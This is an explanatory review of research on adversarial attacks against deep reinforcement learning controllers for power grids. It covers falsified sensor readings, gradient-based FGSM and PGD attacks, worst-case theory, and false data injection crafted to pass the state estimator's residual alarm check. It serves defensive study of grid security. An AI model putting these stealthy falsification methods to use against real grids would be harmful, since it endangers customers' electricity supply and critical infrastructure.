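# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning controllers for power grids: what has been demonstrated

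## Learned grid controllers and how an attack on one is tested

An adversarial attack on a learned grid controller is a deliberate change to the measurements the controller receives, or to the grid it runs, intended to make the controller act harmfully. These controllers are neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have trained such networks, called agents, to run parts of simulated electricity grids and then tried to make them fail. The experiments differ in what the agent controls, what the attacker is allowed to change, and how the experimenters measure the damage.

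The transmission grid carries power over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts, through a mesh of lines that meet at substations. Transformers lower the voltage for the distribution grid, which feeds homes and businesses and usually branches like a tree. A bus is a point where lines and equipment meet, and engineers express its voltage per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value. A transmission operator must always keep each line below the flow at which it overheats (its thermal limit), keep voltage in a safe range, and keep generation equal to consumption (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

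### Five control tasks

**Volt-var control** keeps voltage steady along a distribution grid. Voltage sags as customers draw power and rises where rooftop solar panels push power back. The controller adjusts voltage regulators (transformers with an adjustable ratio), capacitor banks, batteries, and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Capacitors and inverters work through reactive power, measured in vars, which is the part of an alternating-current flow that delivers no net energy but shifts the voltage. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) is an open simulator of the task with four test grids, ranging from 13 buses to 8,500 nodes. The agent reads the voltage at every bus, the current device settings and the charge in the batteries, then chooses new settings once an hour for a simulated day. Voltage must stay within 5% of nominal (0.95 to 1.05 p.u.). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement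 Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives each solar inverter its own agent, for a total of 6 to 38 depending on the grid, and lets the agents in a region share their readings.

**Load-frequency control**, also called automatic generation control, works on a much shorter timescale. When consumption exceeds generation, turbines slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its nominal 50 or 60 hertz; when generation exceeds consumption, the frequency rises. The controller measures this deviation, usually together with the error in the power exchanged with neighbouring areas, and adjusts the output targets of selected generators every few seconds. Frequency must stay in a narrow band, because protection equipment disconnects generators or customers when it strays too far. *Andes_gym* (2022), an open environment for training agents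 on power flow and fast grid dynamics, lists load-frequency control among the tasks to which researchers have already applied deep reinforcement learning.

**Economic dispatch** sets how much each generator produces so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. The inputs are demand, available wind and solar power, and the charge in any storage. The outputs are set-points for generators and batteries, which operators revise every few minutes to every hour. No generator may exceed its capacity and no line its thermal limit. The usual method is to solve an optimal power flow problem, first formulated by Carpentier in 1962, which minimises operating cost subject to the physics of the network. *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021) simulates a closely related task on distribution grids. The agent decides how far to curtail (cut back) renewable output and when to charge or discharge storage. It is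 scored on lost energy plus a penalty for broken limits. The user supplies the network, the pattern of demand, the length of a step and the list of measurements the agent receives.

**Topology control** relieves overloaded lines by rerouting power without changing generation. The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation by reassigning its equipment between two internal conductors (busbars) so that one node of the network becomes two. Both actions cost almost nothing, whereas paying producers to change their output is expensive. The standard simulator is Grid2Op, an open package from the French transmission operator RTE, which uses it to run the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the line flows, generation, consumption and current connections. By default it may act on only one substation and one line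 per step, and must then wait before acting on the same element again. A line's loading is its flow divided by its thermal limit. If the loading stays above 1.0 for too long, the line disconnects automatically and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends in "game over" when a load or generator loses its connection. In the competitions, Grid2Op itself handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, so an agent trained there does not learn to control either.

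Emergency load shedding is a last resort after a fault, cutting off some customers so that voltage can recover for the rest. Electric motors that stall during the fault can hold voltage down for several seconds after protection has cleared it, and the low voltage can spread into a wide outage (*Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (2022) attacks an agent that receives the recent history of voltages at certain buses and the share of load still connected, and outputs the percentage of load to drop at each bus it controls. Voltage must return to 0.95 p.u. within four seconds. The study used RLGC (Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control), an open platform that simulates the grid's behaviour second by second. Huang, Huang and colleagues introduced the platform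 in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and tested load shedding and generator braking on it.

### Why an operator might want a learned controller

The case for learned controllers rests mostly on speed, since a trained network does its computing beforehand and then responds almost at once. For voltage control, Wang and colleagues describe the drawbacks of the two established options. Optimal power flow finds the best settings, but it needs an exact model of the grid and takes too long to follow rapid changes in load. Droop control, in which each inverter reacts to its own voltage by a fixed rule, is quick but ignores conditions elsewhere on the grid. Controlling topology is harder still, because the number of possible configurations grows extremely fast with the size of the grid and the exact optimisation is NP-hard (no known method solves it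 efficiently at scale). As Huang and colleagues observe, engineers design emergency schemes in advance around a worst case or a few typical situations, and today's grids increasingly differ from those.

Renewable generation makes power grids harder to control. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections for the Netherlands in which consumption grows by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by roughly 40%.

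A drawback of reinforcement learning is that it usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system under control, as Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*. This limitation comes from how the training works.

### How the agent learns

Reinforcement learning separates an agent from an environment, here the grid simulator. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the full set of values such as voltages, flows and settings. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, the measurements that reach it. In a clean simulation the state and observation are often identical, and many papers use the words interchangeably, but an attack on measurements makes them differ. The agent then outputs an action $a_t$, for instance a new regulator position. The simulator computes the next state and returns a reward $r_t$, a single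 number that scores the step. An episode is one run from start to finish. It lasts 24 hourly steps in PowerGym, while in Grid2Op it continues in five-minute steps until the agent can no longer keep the grid running or the scenario ends.

The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and the value function records what that total is worth from a given state onward:

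$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, set it at 0.995, so the last hour of a 24-hour day still carries about 89% of the weight of the first. A close relative, the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected total after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the best possible policy it satisfies

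$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. One family of methods trains a network to approximate $Q$: it compares the network's estimate for the present step with the reward received plus the estimate for the next, and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. The policy is then simply to pick the action with the highest $Q$. Chung and Zhang's agent is of this kind and trained for 9,000 simulated days. Another family, which includes the widely used algorithm PPO, adjusts a policy network directly. "Deep" means only that neural networks stand in for tables of values, which would be impossibly large for a real grid.

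This procedure does not force the agent to respect voltage or line limits. The limits enter as penalties in the reward, which Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) give as their motive for attacking such agents in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. An agent that rarely breaks limits has learned to avoid these penalties in situations like those it trained on, but a falsified reading can present it with a different situation.

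### One attack experiment, step by step

Chen and colleagues' set-up is typical. They first train an agent on a clean simulator until its score levels off. They then freeze its weights so that the test results reflect the finished controller. Between the simulator and the agent, they insert software that can alter the measurements before they reach the agent.

1. The simulator holds the true state $s_t$.
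2. The layer adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to a copy of it, within a size limit $\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \epsilon$.
3. The agent receives the altered copy and outputs $a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t)$.
4. The simulator applies that action to the true state and moves on: $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, v_t)$, where $v_t$ stands for outside influences such as demand and sunshine.

The falsified state appears in the third line but not the fourth. Suppose a bus is at 0.94 p.u., below the limit, but the layer reports 1.00, so the agent leaves a capacitor off. The simulator then computes the next hour's voltage from the real conditions with the capacitor off, and the bus is still too low. The false reading affects the grid only through the agent's action, so it does no harm if the agent would have chosen the same action without it.

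Harm can nevertheless continue after the false readings stop. If they lead the agent to drain a battery at noon, the battery will still be empty in the evening, even if the readings are accurate by then. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, falsified readings led the agent to charge a battery during peak demand, and a line stayed overloaded for more than eight hours of a 24-hour run.

When the episode ends, the experimenters count violations in the grid's true states. They repeat this over many episodes (200 test samples in this case) and compare the results with those of the same agent given unaltered readings.

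### What the attacker may change and know

The experiment above is an observation attack, which falsifies the data the agent receives without changing the grid. Chen and colleagues explicitly forbid their attacker to alter a voltage or cut a line. A physical-disturbance attack changes the grid itself, typically by disconnecting a line, and the agent receives accurate measurements of the damaged network. The 2020 L2RPN competition at the NeurIPS conference included an opponent of this sort, which attacked certain lines while the contestants' agents tried to keep the grid running. This tests something different from an observation attack, because operators already plan for losing a line. Van der Sar and colleagues note that transmission operators normally keep the grid secure against the failure of any single component, a rule called N-1. An agent that fails when a line is lost may therefore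 be a poor operator even without an adversary. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists rewards, actions and the policy itself as targets. Grid researchers have studied the case where an attacker takes over one of several cooperating agents and controls its actions.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ or $\delta$, caps the size of an observation attack. The number means little without its norm, the way of measuring size. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each reading separately, an $\ell_2$ budget caps the combined change across all of them, and an $\ell_0$ budget caps how many readings the attacker may touch. Units matter too. Chung and Zhang allow a change of up to 0.1 in each voltage reading. If that is in per unit, as PowerGym's voltages are, the budget is as wide as the whole permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05, and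 a bus at a dangerous 0.93 could appear as a comfortable 1.03. Chen and colleagues allow 5% of the rescaled state. Experimenters usually defend a small budget on the ground that small changes escape detection. Size alone does not ensure that, since the voltages of neighbouring buses constrain one another and a small but inconsistent change could still stand out. (Formal models of the adversary treat the budget as a set of permitted false states around each true one.)

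How much the attacker knows falls into three levels:

- *White-box*: the attacker has the agent's network in full. It can compute the gradient, which shows how each reading should move to push the agent toward a bad action. FGSM takes one such step; PGD takes many small ones, pulling the result back inside the budget each time.
- *Gray-box*: the attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the grid model or the training algorithm, but not the trained weights.
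- *Black-box*: the attacker knows only inputs and outputs, or less.

Black-box attackers differ considerably in strength. The one in Chen and colleagues' test never sees the agent's weights, but it can query the agent repeatedly, changing one reading slightly at a time to estimate the gradient from the responses. The one in the load-shedding study uses a transfer attack, preparing false readings against a different agent whose weights it knows and then using them on the real target. Chen and colleagues call their query setting realistic because operators guard their algorithms closely. Unlimited queries to a controller inside an operator's network still seem a lot to assume, and every observation attack, black-box or not, presumes that someone can rewrite measurements in transit.

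A random baseline shows how much the attacker's calculation adds. For observation attacks, the baseline is random noise under the same budget, and for line attacks it is random outages under the same rules. On a six-bus grid, Chen and colleagues' PPO agent averaged a reward of −0.13 with clean readings, −3.11 under random noise and −5.91 under the computed attack. Random noise alone therefore caused about half of the loss, which reflects the agent's fragility more than the attacker's skill. Their second agent, trained with an algorithm called A2C, went from −0.31 to −0.76 under noise and to −3.06 under attack, so most of its loss came from the attacker's calculation. They also attacked a conventional controller that plans with an approximate grid model, and its reward fell only from −0.67 to −0.73. Without that comparison, one cannot tell whether the learned policy is the weak point or whether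 any controller would have failed on the same false data.

### Counting the damage

Reward is the easiest outcome to report, and most papers report it. It is a poor measure of danger because it adds together outcomes that matter very differently to customers. PowerGym's reward combines penalties for voltage violations, equipment wear and power losses. With the weights that Fan and colleagues print for their 13-bus grid, a bus that sits at 0.90 p.u. for an hour, well outside the permitted band, lowers the reward by 0.05. A regulator that moves two positions lowers it by 0.06, and losing an extra 1% of the total power lowers it by 0.1. An attack could therefore greatly reduce the reward by making regulators move back and forth while every customer's voltage stays within the permitted band, and another could push a bus far outside the band with little effect on the reward.

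In Chung and Zhang's results, the two measures ranked the attacks in opposite orders. They tested two attack methods with the same budget against an ordinary volt-var agent on PowerGym's 123-bus grid over 50 simulated days.

| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per hourly step | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |

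FGSM reduced the agent's reward more, but PGD caused nearly twice as many violations. Chung and Zhang argue that PGD's many small corrections steer the agent more precisely toward actions it would itself rate as bad, while FGSM pushes 92% of the voltage readings to the edge of the budget. They do not break the lost reward into its parts, so why the blunter FGSM attack reduced reward more remains a guess. The first column shows that the agent broke the voltage limit about once every two hours without any attack, so only the violations above that rate are due to the attack.

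Other reward formulas distort results in different ways. Gym-ANM cuts the reward off at a fixed minimum, so a bad step and a catastrophic one can score the same. Chen and colleagues impose a large penalty whenever an action leaves the simulator without a valid power-flow solution, so a few such failures can dominate an average.

Physical counts are better, though each misses something. Voltages of 0.949 and 0.80 per unit each count as one violation, so the depth of the worst excursion should be reported too. For lines, the useful figures are how many exceed their thermal limit and for how long, since a line tolerates a brief overload but trips after a long one. The common measure in Grid2Op is the number of steps survived before game over, where twelve steps make an hour. It captures collapse well but misses near misses, because a grid that spent the day with a line at 99% of its limit scores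 the same as one that ran with ample room. After an emergency, the useful measures are whether voltage recovered within the allowed number of seconds and how much load the agent cut off to restore it.

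## Theory: falsified measurements and worst-case decisions

An attack experiment measures the harm from the false readings that one attacker found, and a better attacker with the same budget might have found worse ones. Theory can address the worst case directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Chung and Zhang later applied it to volt-var control.

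### The state-adversarial decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of the training loop described earlier. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching each next state, which depend only on the present state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who can replace the true state $s$ only with a state from a set $B(s)$. The attacker's strategy $\nu$ maps $s$ to one member of this set, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. For example, if the true voltage is 1.02 p.u. and the attacker's budget is 0.05, $B(s)$ is the range from 0.97 to 1.07.

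The attacker wants the agent's total reward to be as low as possible. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value is

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

The policy acts on the false state $\hat s$, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state $s$. The term $\gamma \tilde V(s')$ adds future harm to the attacker's objective.

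Zhang and colleagues prove that this equation has a solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. Once the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are false readings and whose reward is the negative of the agent's. Under the usual conditions, a worst attacker therefore exists and gains nothing by randomising. An experimenter can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which is the idea behind *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). An exact solution would have to cover every state, which is infeasible for a grid with hundreds of continuous readings, so experiments on grids approximate it.

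### Why an optimal policy may not exist

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy does at least as well as every other from every starting state, and it can be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Zhang and colleagues show that neither property is guaranteed when an attacker can falsify the state the agent observes. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move", where moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns one point for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns a point at every step has a discounted total of 100. The attacker can report any state as any other.

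| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the policy in the top row is optimal and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing. The attacker reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, so every action is wrong. The other three policies ignore the reading, so falsifying it has no effect on them.

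A policy can earn 100 from state 2 only if it stays whatever state it reads, because the attacker would exploit any reading that made it move. Such a policy earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50, so no policy is best from every state. The coin toss also beats each deterministic policy from at least one state, so considering only deterministic policies can exclude worthwhile policies.

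The attacker in this example is much stronger than one who can shift a voltage reading by a few percent. The theorem also shows only that an optimal policy does not always exist, so a particular grid control problem may still have one. If it doesn't, the designer must decide how much each starting condition matters before calling any policy the most robust. The controller that best withstands false readings on a hot afternoon with heavy demand may do worse than another on a sunny spring day with low demand.

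### The shape of the policy

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much reward the worst attacker can remove:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]\max|R|$. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ compares the agent's action probabilities under the true and false readings, and is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the agent would never take the same action under both. The size of the perturbation appears only through the set $B(s)$, and the loss depends on how differently the agent acts within that set.

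The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Chung and Zhang use, $\alpha$ is about 79,600 times the largest reward, while the gap between the best and worst possible totals is only 400 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%. For an agent that always takes its highest-rated action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative if the attacker can change the agent's choice in even one state. The bound's practical use is in training, where a designer can penalise the agent for reacting differently to neighbouring readings. Several defences build on that idea.

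A one-bus example shows the same dependence in volts. Suppose a feeder's voltage is $v = 1.03 + 0.1q$, where $q$ is the reactive power that an inverter injects, negative when it absorbs. A simple droop rule sets $q = -5(m - 1)$, where $m$ is the voltage reading. With true readings $m = v$, so

$$v - 1 = 0.03 - 0.5(v - 1),$$

and the voltage settles at 1.02. If an attacker lowers every reading by 0.05, then $m = v - 0.05$ and the equation becomes $v - 1 = 0.03 - 0.5(v - 1.05)$. The voltage settles at about 1.037, and the inverter now injects reactive power where it should absorb it. The voltage is worse but still within the band of 0.95 to 1.05.

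A learned policy used in place of the rule could behave sensibly at most readings but jump to $q = +0.5$ at a reading of 0.987.

| Controller | Reading | Reactive power $q$ | True voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droop rule, true reading | 1.020 | −0.10 | 1.020 |
| Droop rule, reading lowered by 0.05 | 0.987 | +0.07 | 1.037 |
| Learned policy at the same false reading | 0.987 | +0.50 | 1.080 |

The droop rule passes on only a third of the error, and the attacker would have to lower the reading by 0.09 to push the voltage past 1.05. The learned policy breaks the limit at the same reading. The damage therefore depends on the controller as well as the size of the falsification, so an experiment that reports only the attack budget doesn't fully explain the damage.

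Training might well leave such a jump in place. If the feeder really were at 0.987 with the inverter idle, injecting 0.5 would raise it to 1.037, which is within limits. A reward that penalises only voltage violations would therefore not train the agent out of that response, and tests on clean data would not reveal it either. The attack may last only one step, because once the true voltage is 1.08, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 cannot report less than 1.03, and the policy may then correct itself. If the controller acts once an hour, though, customers would already have had an hour of overvoltage.

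### What FGSM and PGD compute

On a feeder with one reading, an attacker could try every value between 0.97 and 1.07. With a hundred readings, trying every combination is impossible, so the attacker needs a way to search. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) both start from a loss, a number that measures how close the agent is to doing what the attacker wants. Chung and Zhang set the attacker's target to the action with the lowest $Q$ in the current state, which is the action the agent rates worst.

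The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each reading. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the readings. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering that reading favours the target action, and moves every reading by the full budget in that direction. If the loss changed linearly with the readings within the budget, this single step would be the best possible attack.

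Deep networks are nonlinear, so a direction that helps the attacker at the true reading may stop helping partway to the edge of the budget. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after each small step. In Chung and Zhang's test, PGD left 44% of the voltage readings at the edge of the budget, less than half as many as FGSM, but lowered the agent's $Q$ estimate by twice as much (1.88 against 0.93).

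Neither method solves the worst-case equation. Each looks for a harmful reading at the present step. $Q$ accounts for the future, but an agent trained on clean data learns $Q$ as if later readings will be accurate. A gradient-based search can also miss a weakness. If the learned policy on the feeder is flat around 1.02 and jumps only near 0.987, the gradient at 1.02 is zero and doesn't show which way to change the reading.

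Testing an agent against only a weak attack can make it look robust when it isn't, as Zhang and colleagues' tests on simulated walking robots show. One PPO agent, on the Walker2d task, averaged a reward of 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 under random noise. An attack that followed the agent's own value network reduced the reward only to 4,589, a smaller drop than the noise caused. With the same budget, a stronger attack of their own design, which first learns a new $Q$ function for the frozen policy, reduced it to 914. The value-network attack fails because it looks for a false state that the network rates as poor, while the attacker needs a false state that makes the agent take a poor action in the true state.

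For grid controllers too, a small loss under FGSM is only weak evidence of safety, while a large loss is good evidence of a weakness because the attack itself demonstrates it.

### What the model leaves out in a grid

The state-adversarial process covers attacks on readings during operation. Physical-disturbance attacks change the transition probabilities instead, and the robust Markov decision process covers those. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to changed transition probabilities, so a proof or defence under that name may give no protection against false readings. The state-adversarial process also does not cover tampering with rewards during training.

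A second gap is that the agent in this model sees the whole state when no one is attacking, whereas real controllers often see only part of the grid. The usual model for a partial view is the partially observable decision process, in which, as Wu and colleagues describe, the agent updates a belief about the true state from its past observations and actions. But this process assigns fixed probabilities to observations, which Zhang and colleagues point out cannot represent an attacker who picks the worst observation. A grid agent with few sensors and a data link open to attack faces both problems.

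Attacks that depend on time or past readings are harder to model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule based only on the current state, and they leave other attackers to future work. This assumption does not weaken the attacker against a fixed policy without memory, because the attacker's own problem is then an ordinary decision process. But some grid agents have a kind of memory, such as the load-shedding agent that reads recent voltages. Detectors may also watch how quickly a reading changes. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) models several such detectors, and to evade them the attacker has to keep each false reading close to the previous one. A set $B(s)$ that depends only on the true state cannot represent that limit unless the modeller adds the last false reading to the state.

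The theory also measures harm by the reward, so its worst-case attacker may not be the one who does the most damage to the grid.

### False data injection on state estimation

The definition allows $B(s)$ to contain only the false readings that would pass the operator's own checks, rather than every reading in a box around the true ones. Chung and Zhang limit only the size of the change, as do Zhang and colleagues in their experiments. Whether that makes the attack unrealistic depends on the checks, which power engineers studied long before anyone attacked a learned controller.

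Because individual meter readings can be wrong, a control centre runs state estimation, which fits the grid's voltages and angles to all the readings at once. In the simplified linear form (the "DC" model, which considers only real power), the readings are $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the state, $H$ encodes the network's layout and line parameters, and $e$ is noise. The estimator finds the state $\hat x$ that best fits the readings. Bad-data detection then raises an alarm if the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat x\rVert$, exceeds a threshold.

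Suppose two equally accurate meters on one bus both read 1.02. If an attacker lowers one of them by 0.05, the best estimate is 0.995, each meter disagrees with it by 0.025, and the alarm may sound. If the attacker lowers both, the estimate is 0.97 and the residual is zero. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) generalised this in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any chosen error $c$ in the state. The estimate becomes $\hat x + c$, and the new residual is

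$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x,$$

exactly the old one. Whatever threshold the operator sets, the attack triggers no alarm that the honest readings would not have triggered. In the full alternating-current model, where the readings are a nonlinear function $h(x)$, the corresponding injection is $a = h(\hat x + c) - h(\hat x)$, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) sets out. The damage then spreads to whatever uses the estimate, including economic dispatch and the analysis of possible equipment failures.

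This attack and an adversarial perturbation both falsify measurements, but they exploit different weaknesses.

| | False data injection on state estimation | Adversarial perturbation of an agent's readings |
|---|---|---|
| What it deceives | The state estimator and its residual check | The trained policy |
| What the attacker needs to know | The grid's layout and line parameters | The policy's gradients, or a substitute agent, or the policy's responses to queries |
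| What limits the change | Consistency with the grid equations and access to enough meters | The perturbation budget |
| When it succeeds | The estimate is wrong and no alarm sounds | The agent takes a harmful action |

Knowing the grid model does not reveal the agent's policy, or the reverse. An engineer with the complete grid model but no access to the policy could shift the state estimate without raising an alarm and find that the agent's action barely changes. Someone who stole the policy's network weights but had no grid model could compute a perturbation that would mislead the agent, but that bad-data detection would flag immediately.

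The attacker may also need to know less about the grid model than the linear theory suggests. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, build consistent false data from measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations. They report that residual checks may fail to distinguish this data from normal data in the full alternating-current model.

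### Passing the check and misleading the network

An attacker who wants both results must satisfy both conditions with the same falsified readings. Researchers have studied this mainly for neural networks that detect false data, which operators could add to the residual check. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) models the injection as the original false data plus a perturbation meant to fool the neural network. It requires the sum to satisfy the grid constraint, because otherwise the residual check would remove the data even if the network were fooled. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) seeks the smallest perturbation that passes both checks, mostly for an attacker with full knowledge of the neural network.

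The grid constraint makes a large difference to FGSM attacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a power-engineering task force report, compares FGSM in image recognition with FGSM against a neural false-data detector, using 2025 results by Chen, Xu, Zheng and Lakshminarayana. In image recognition, a slightly larger perturbation quickly raises the attacker's success rate, while the picture looks almost unchanged to a person. Against the detector, the success rate stayed low as the perturbation grew, and the residual rose steadily, crossing the alarm threshold before the attack became reliable.

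Attacks are still possible under this constraint. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, researchers have adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, a more careful method from image research, by starting from false data that already passes the residual check and adding a perturbation that still lets it pass. This evades both the check and the network. However, the more often the attack succeeds, the more the perturbation alters the original injection, which weakens the physical effect the attacker wanted.

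These results concern detectors and apply only partly to controllers. An attacker evading a detector has to preserve an earlier injection that serves another goal, whereas an attacker targeting a controller aims directly to cause a harmful action and has no earlier injection to preserve. The lesson about budgets does apply to controllers. Where a residual check screens the data, a separate limit on the change to each reading still allows many falsifications that the check would reject before they reached the agent. This protection requires more independent readings than unknowns; otherwise, any falsification fits perfectly and the residual is always zero. Some of the dispatch and microgrid experiments require attacks to pass the check.

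Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to falsified data that passes a check. Haider and colleagues computed the best stealthy attack on the standard frequency and voltage controls of simulated 39-bus and 118-bus grids. An attack counted as stealthy if it stayed within a rate-of-change limit. The attack raised the total deviation in frequency and voltage to 3.3 times its normal level on the smaller grid and 8.1 times on the larger. Replacing the fixed limits with ones learned from normal operation reduced the attacker's score by 15.5% to 55%, but some stealthy attack remained possible in every configuration.

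## Steady-state simulations: falsified readings in voltage control

Researchers who attack volt-var agents mostly use quasi-static simulation. At each hourly step, the simulator solves the power-flow equations once to find the voltages and currents at which the grid would settle, given the loads, solar output and device settings. PowerGym uses OpenDSS, an open power-flow solver, for this calculation. The results show whether a bus's voltage has left the permitted band, whether a line is overloaded and how much energy the grid wastes.

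A quasi-static simulation assumes that the grid settles. Suppose the inverter on the one-bus feeder from the previous section, with voltage $v = 1.03 + 0.1q$, had a steeper droop rule, $q = -12(v - 1)$. The two equations have a solution at 1.014, well within limits, and the simulator would report that value. But a real inverter measures the voltage, adjusts, and measures again. Starting from 1.03, the voltage would go to 0.994, 1.037, 0.985, 1.048, 0.973 and then 1.062, each swing wider than the last. An hourly simulation can show swings from one hour to the next, but not those within an hour.

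As Fan and colleagues explain, PowerGym also runs every simulated day to its last step, however bad the voltages become, and no protection equipment disconnects an inverter or a customer along the way. Chung and Zhang write that their method maintains "voltage stability", but the simulation can support only the narrower claim that voltages stayed within limits. Some tasks need a finer simulator. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, for example, examines a single deep Q-network that controls both voltage and frequency in a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, where frequency can change within seconds.

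### A deep Q-network on a 123-bus feeder

Chung and Zhang put solar inverters on 20 buses of PowerGym's 123-bus grid and trained one agent to control the inverters along with the grid's regulators, capacitors and batteries. The agent is a double deep Q-network, which uses one network to pick the next action and another to score it, because a single network tends to overestimate the value of actions. They used ten of PowerGym's 15 daily load profiles for training, two for evaluation and three for testing. They also scaled the loads at random to between 80% and 120%, so the 50 test days are variations on three daily patterns.

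The attacker has full knowledge of the trained network and can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, but cannot alter the agent's other inputs, such as battery charge and the last device settings. Over the 50 days, violations averaged 13 a day without an attack, 60 under FGSM and 109 under PGD. The mean daily reward fell from −7.11 without an attack to −23.34 under FGSM and −19.96 under PGD.

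These averages may understate how bad an attacked day is. Chung and Zhang attacked each training episode with a probability of one half, and they say they used the same attack parameters in testing. If those include the probability, about half the test days were free of attacks and the others were roughly twice as bad as the averages suggest.

#### Why the two measures disagree

Chung and Zhang's explanation is that PGD steers the agent more precisely. This explains why PGD causes more violations, but not why FGSM reduces reward more. If anything, it makes the reward result harder to understand, since an attack that finds actions with lower $Q$ should reduce reward more.

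The reward formula limits how much of the loss under FGSM voltage violations can explain. Chung and Zhang take the formula from PowerGym, which penalizes a voltage violation only by how far the voltage is outside its limits. Voltages in PowerGym usually lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the penalty for one violation is at most about 0.15, and FGSM's 60 violations a day can explain at most 9 of the 23.34 points lost. If Chung and Zhang kept PowerGym's weights, at least 14 points came from penalties for device switching, battery use and power losses. On clean data, those penalties cannot have exceeded 7.11, the whole daily loss, so FGSM must have at least doubled them.

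Switching alone could cause this. PowerGym's penalty for moving a regulator by one position is 1/33 of a point, so seven extra points a day correspond to about ten extra positions an hour across seven regulators with 33 positions each. FGSM moves 92% of the voltage readings by the full budget, and if the pattern of raised and lowered readings changes from hour to hour, the agent may well keep moving its regulators back and forth. This is a guess, because Chung and Zhang report switching only for the agents they hardened against attack.

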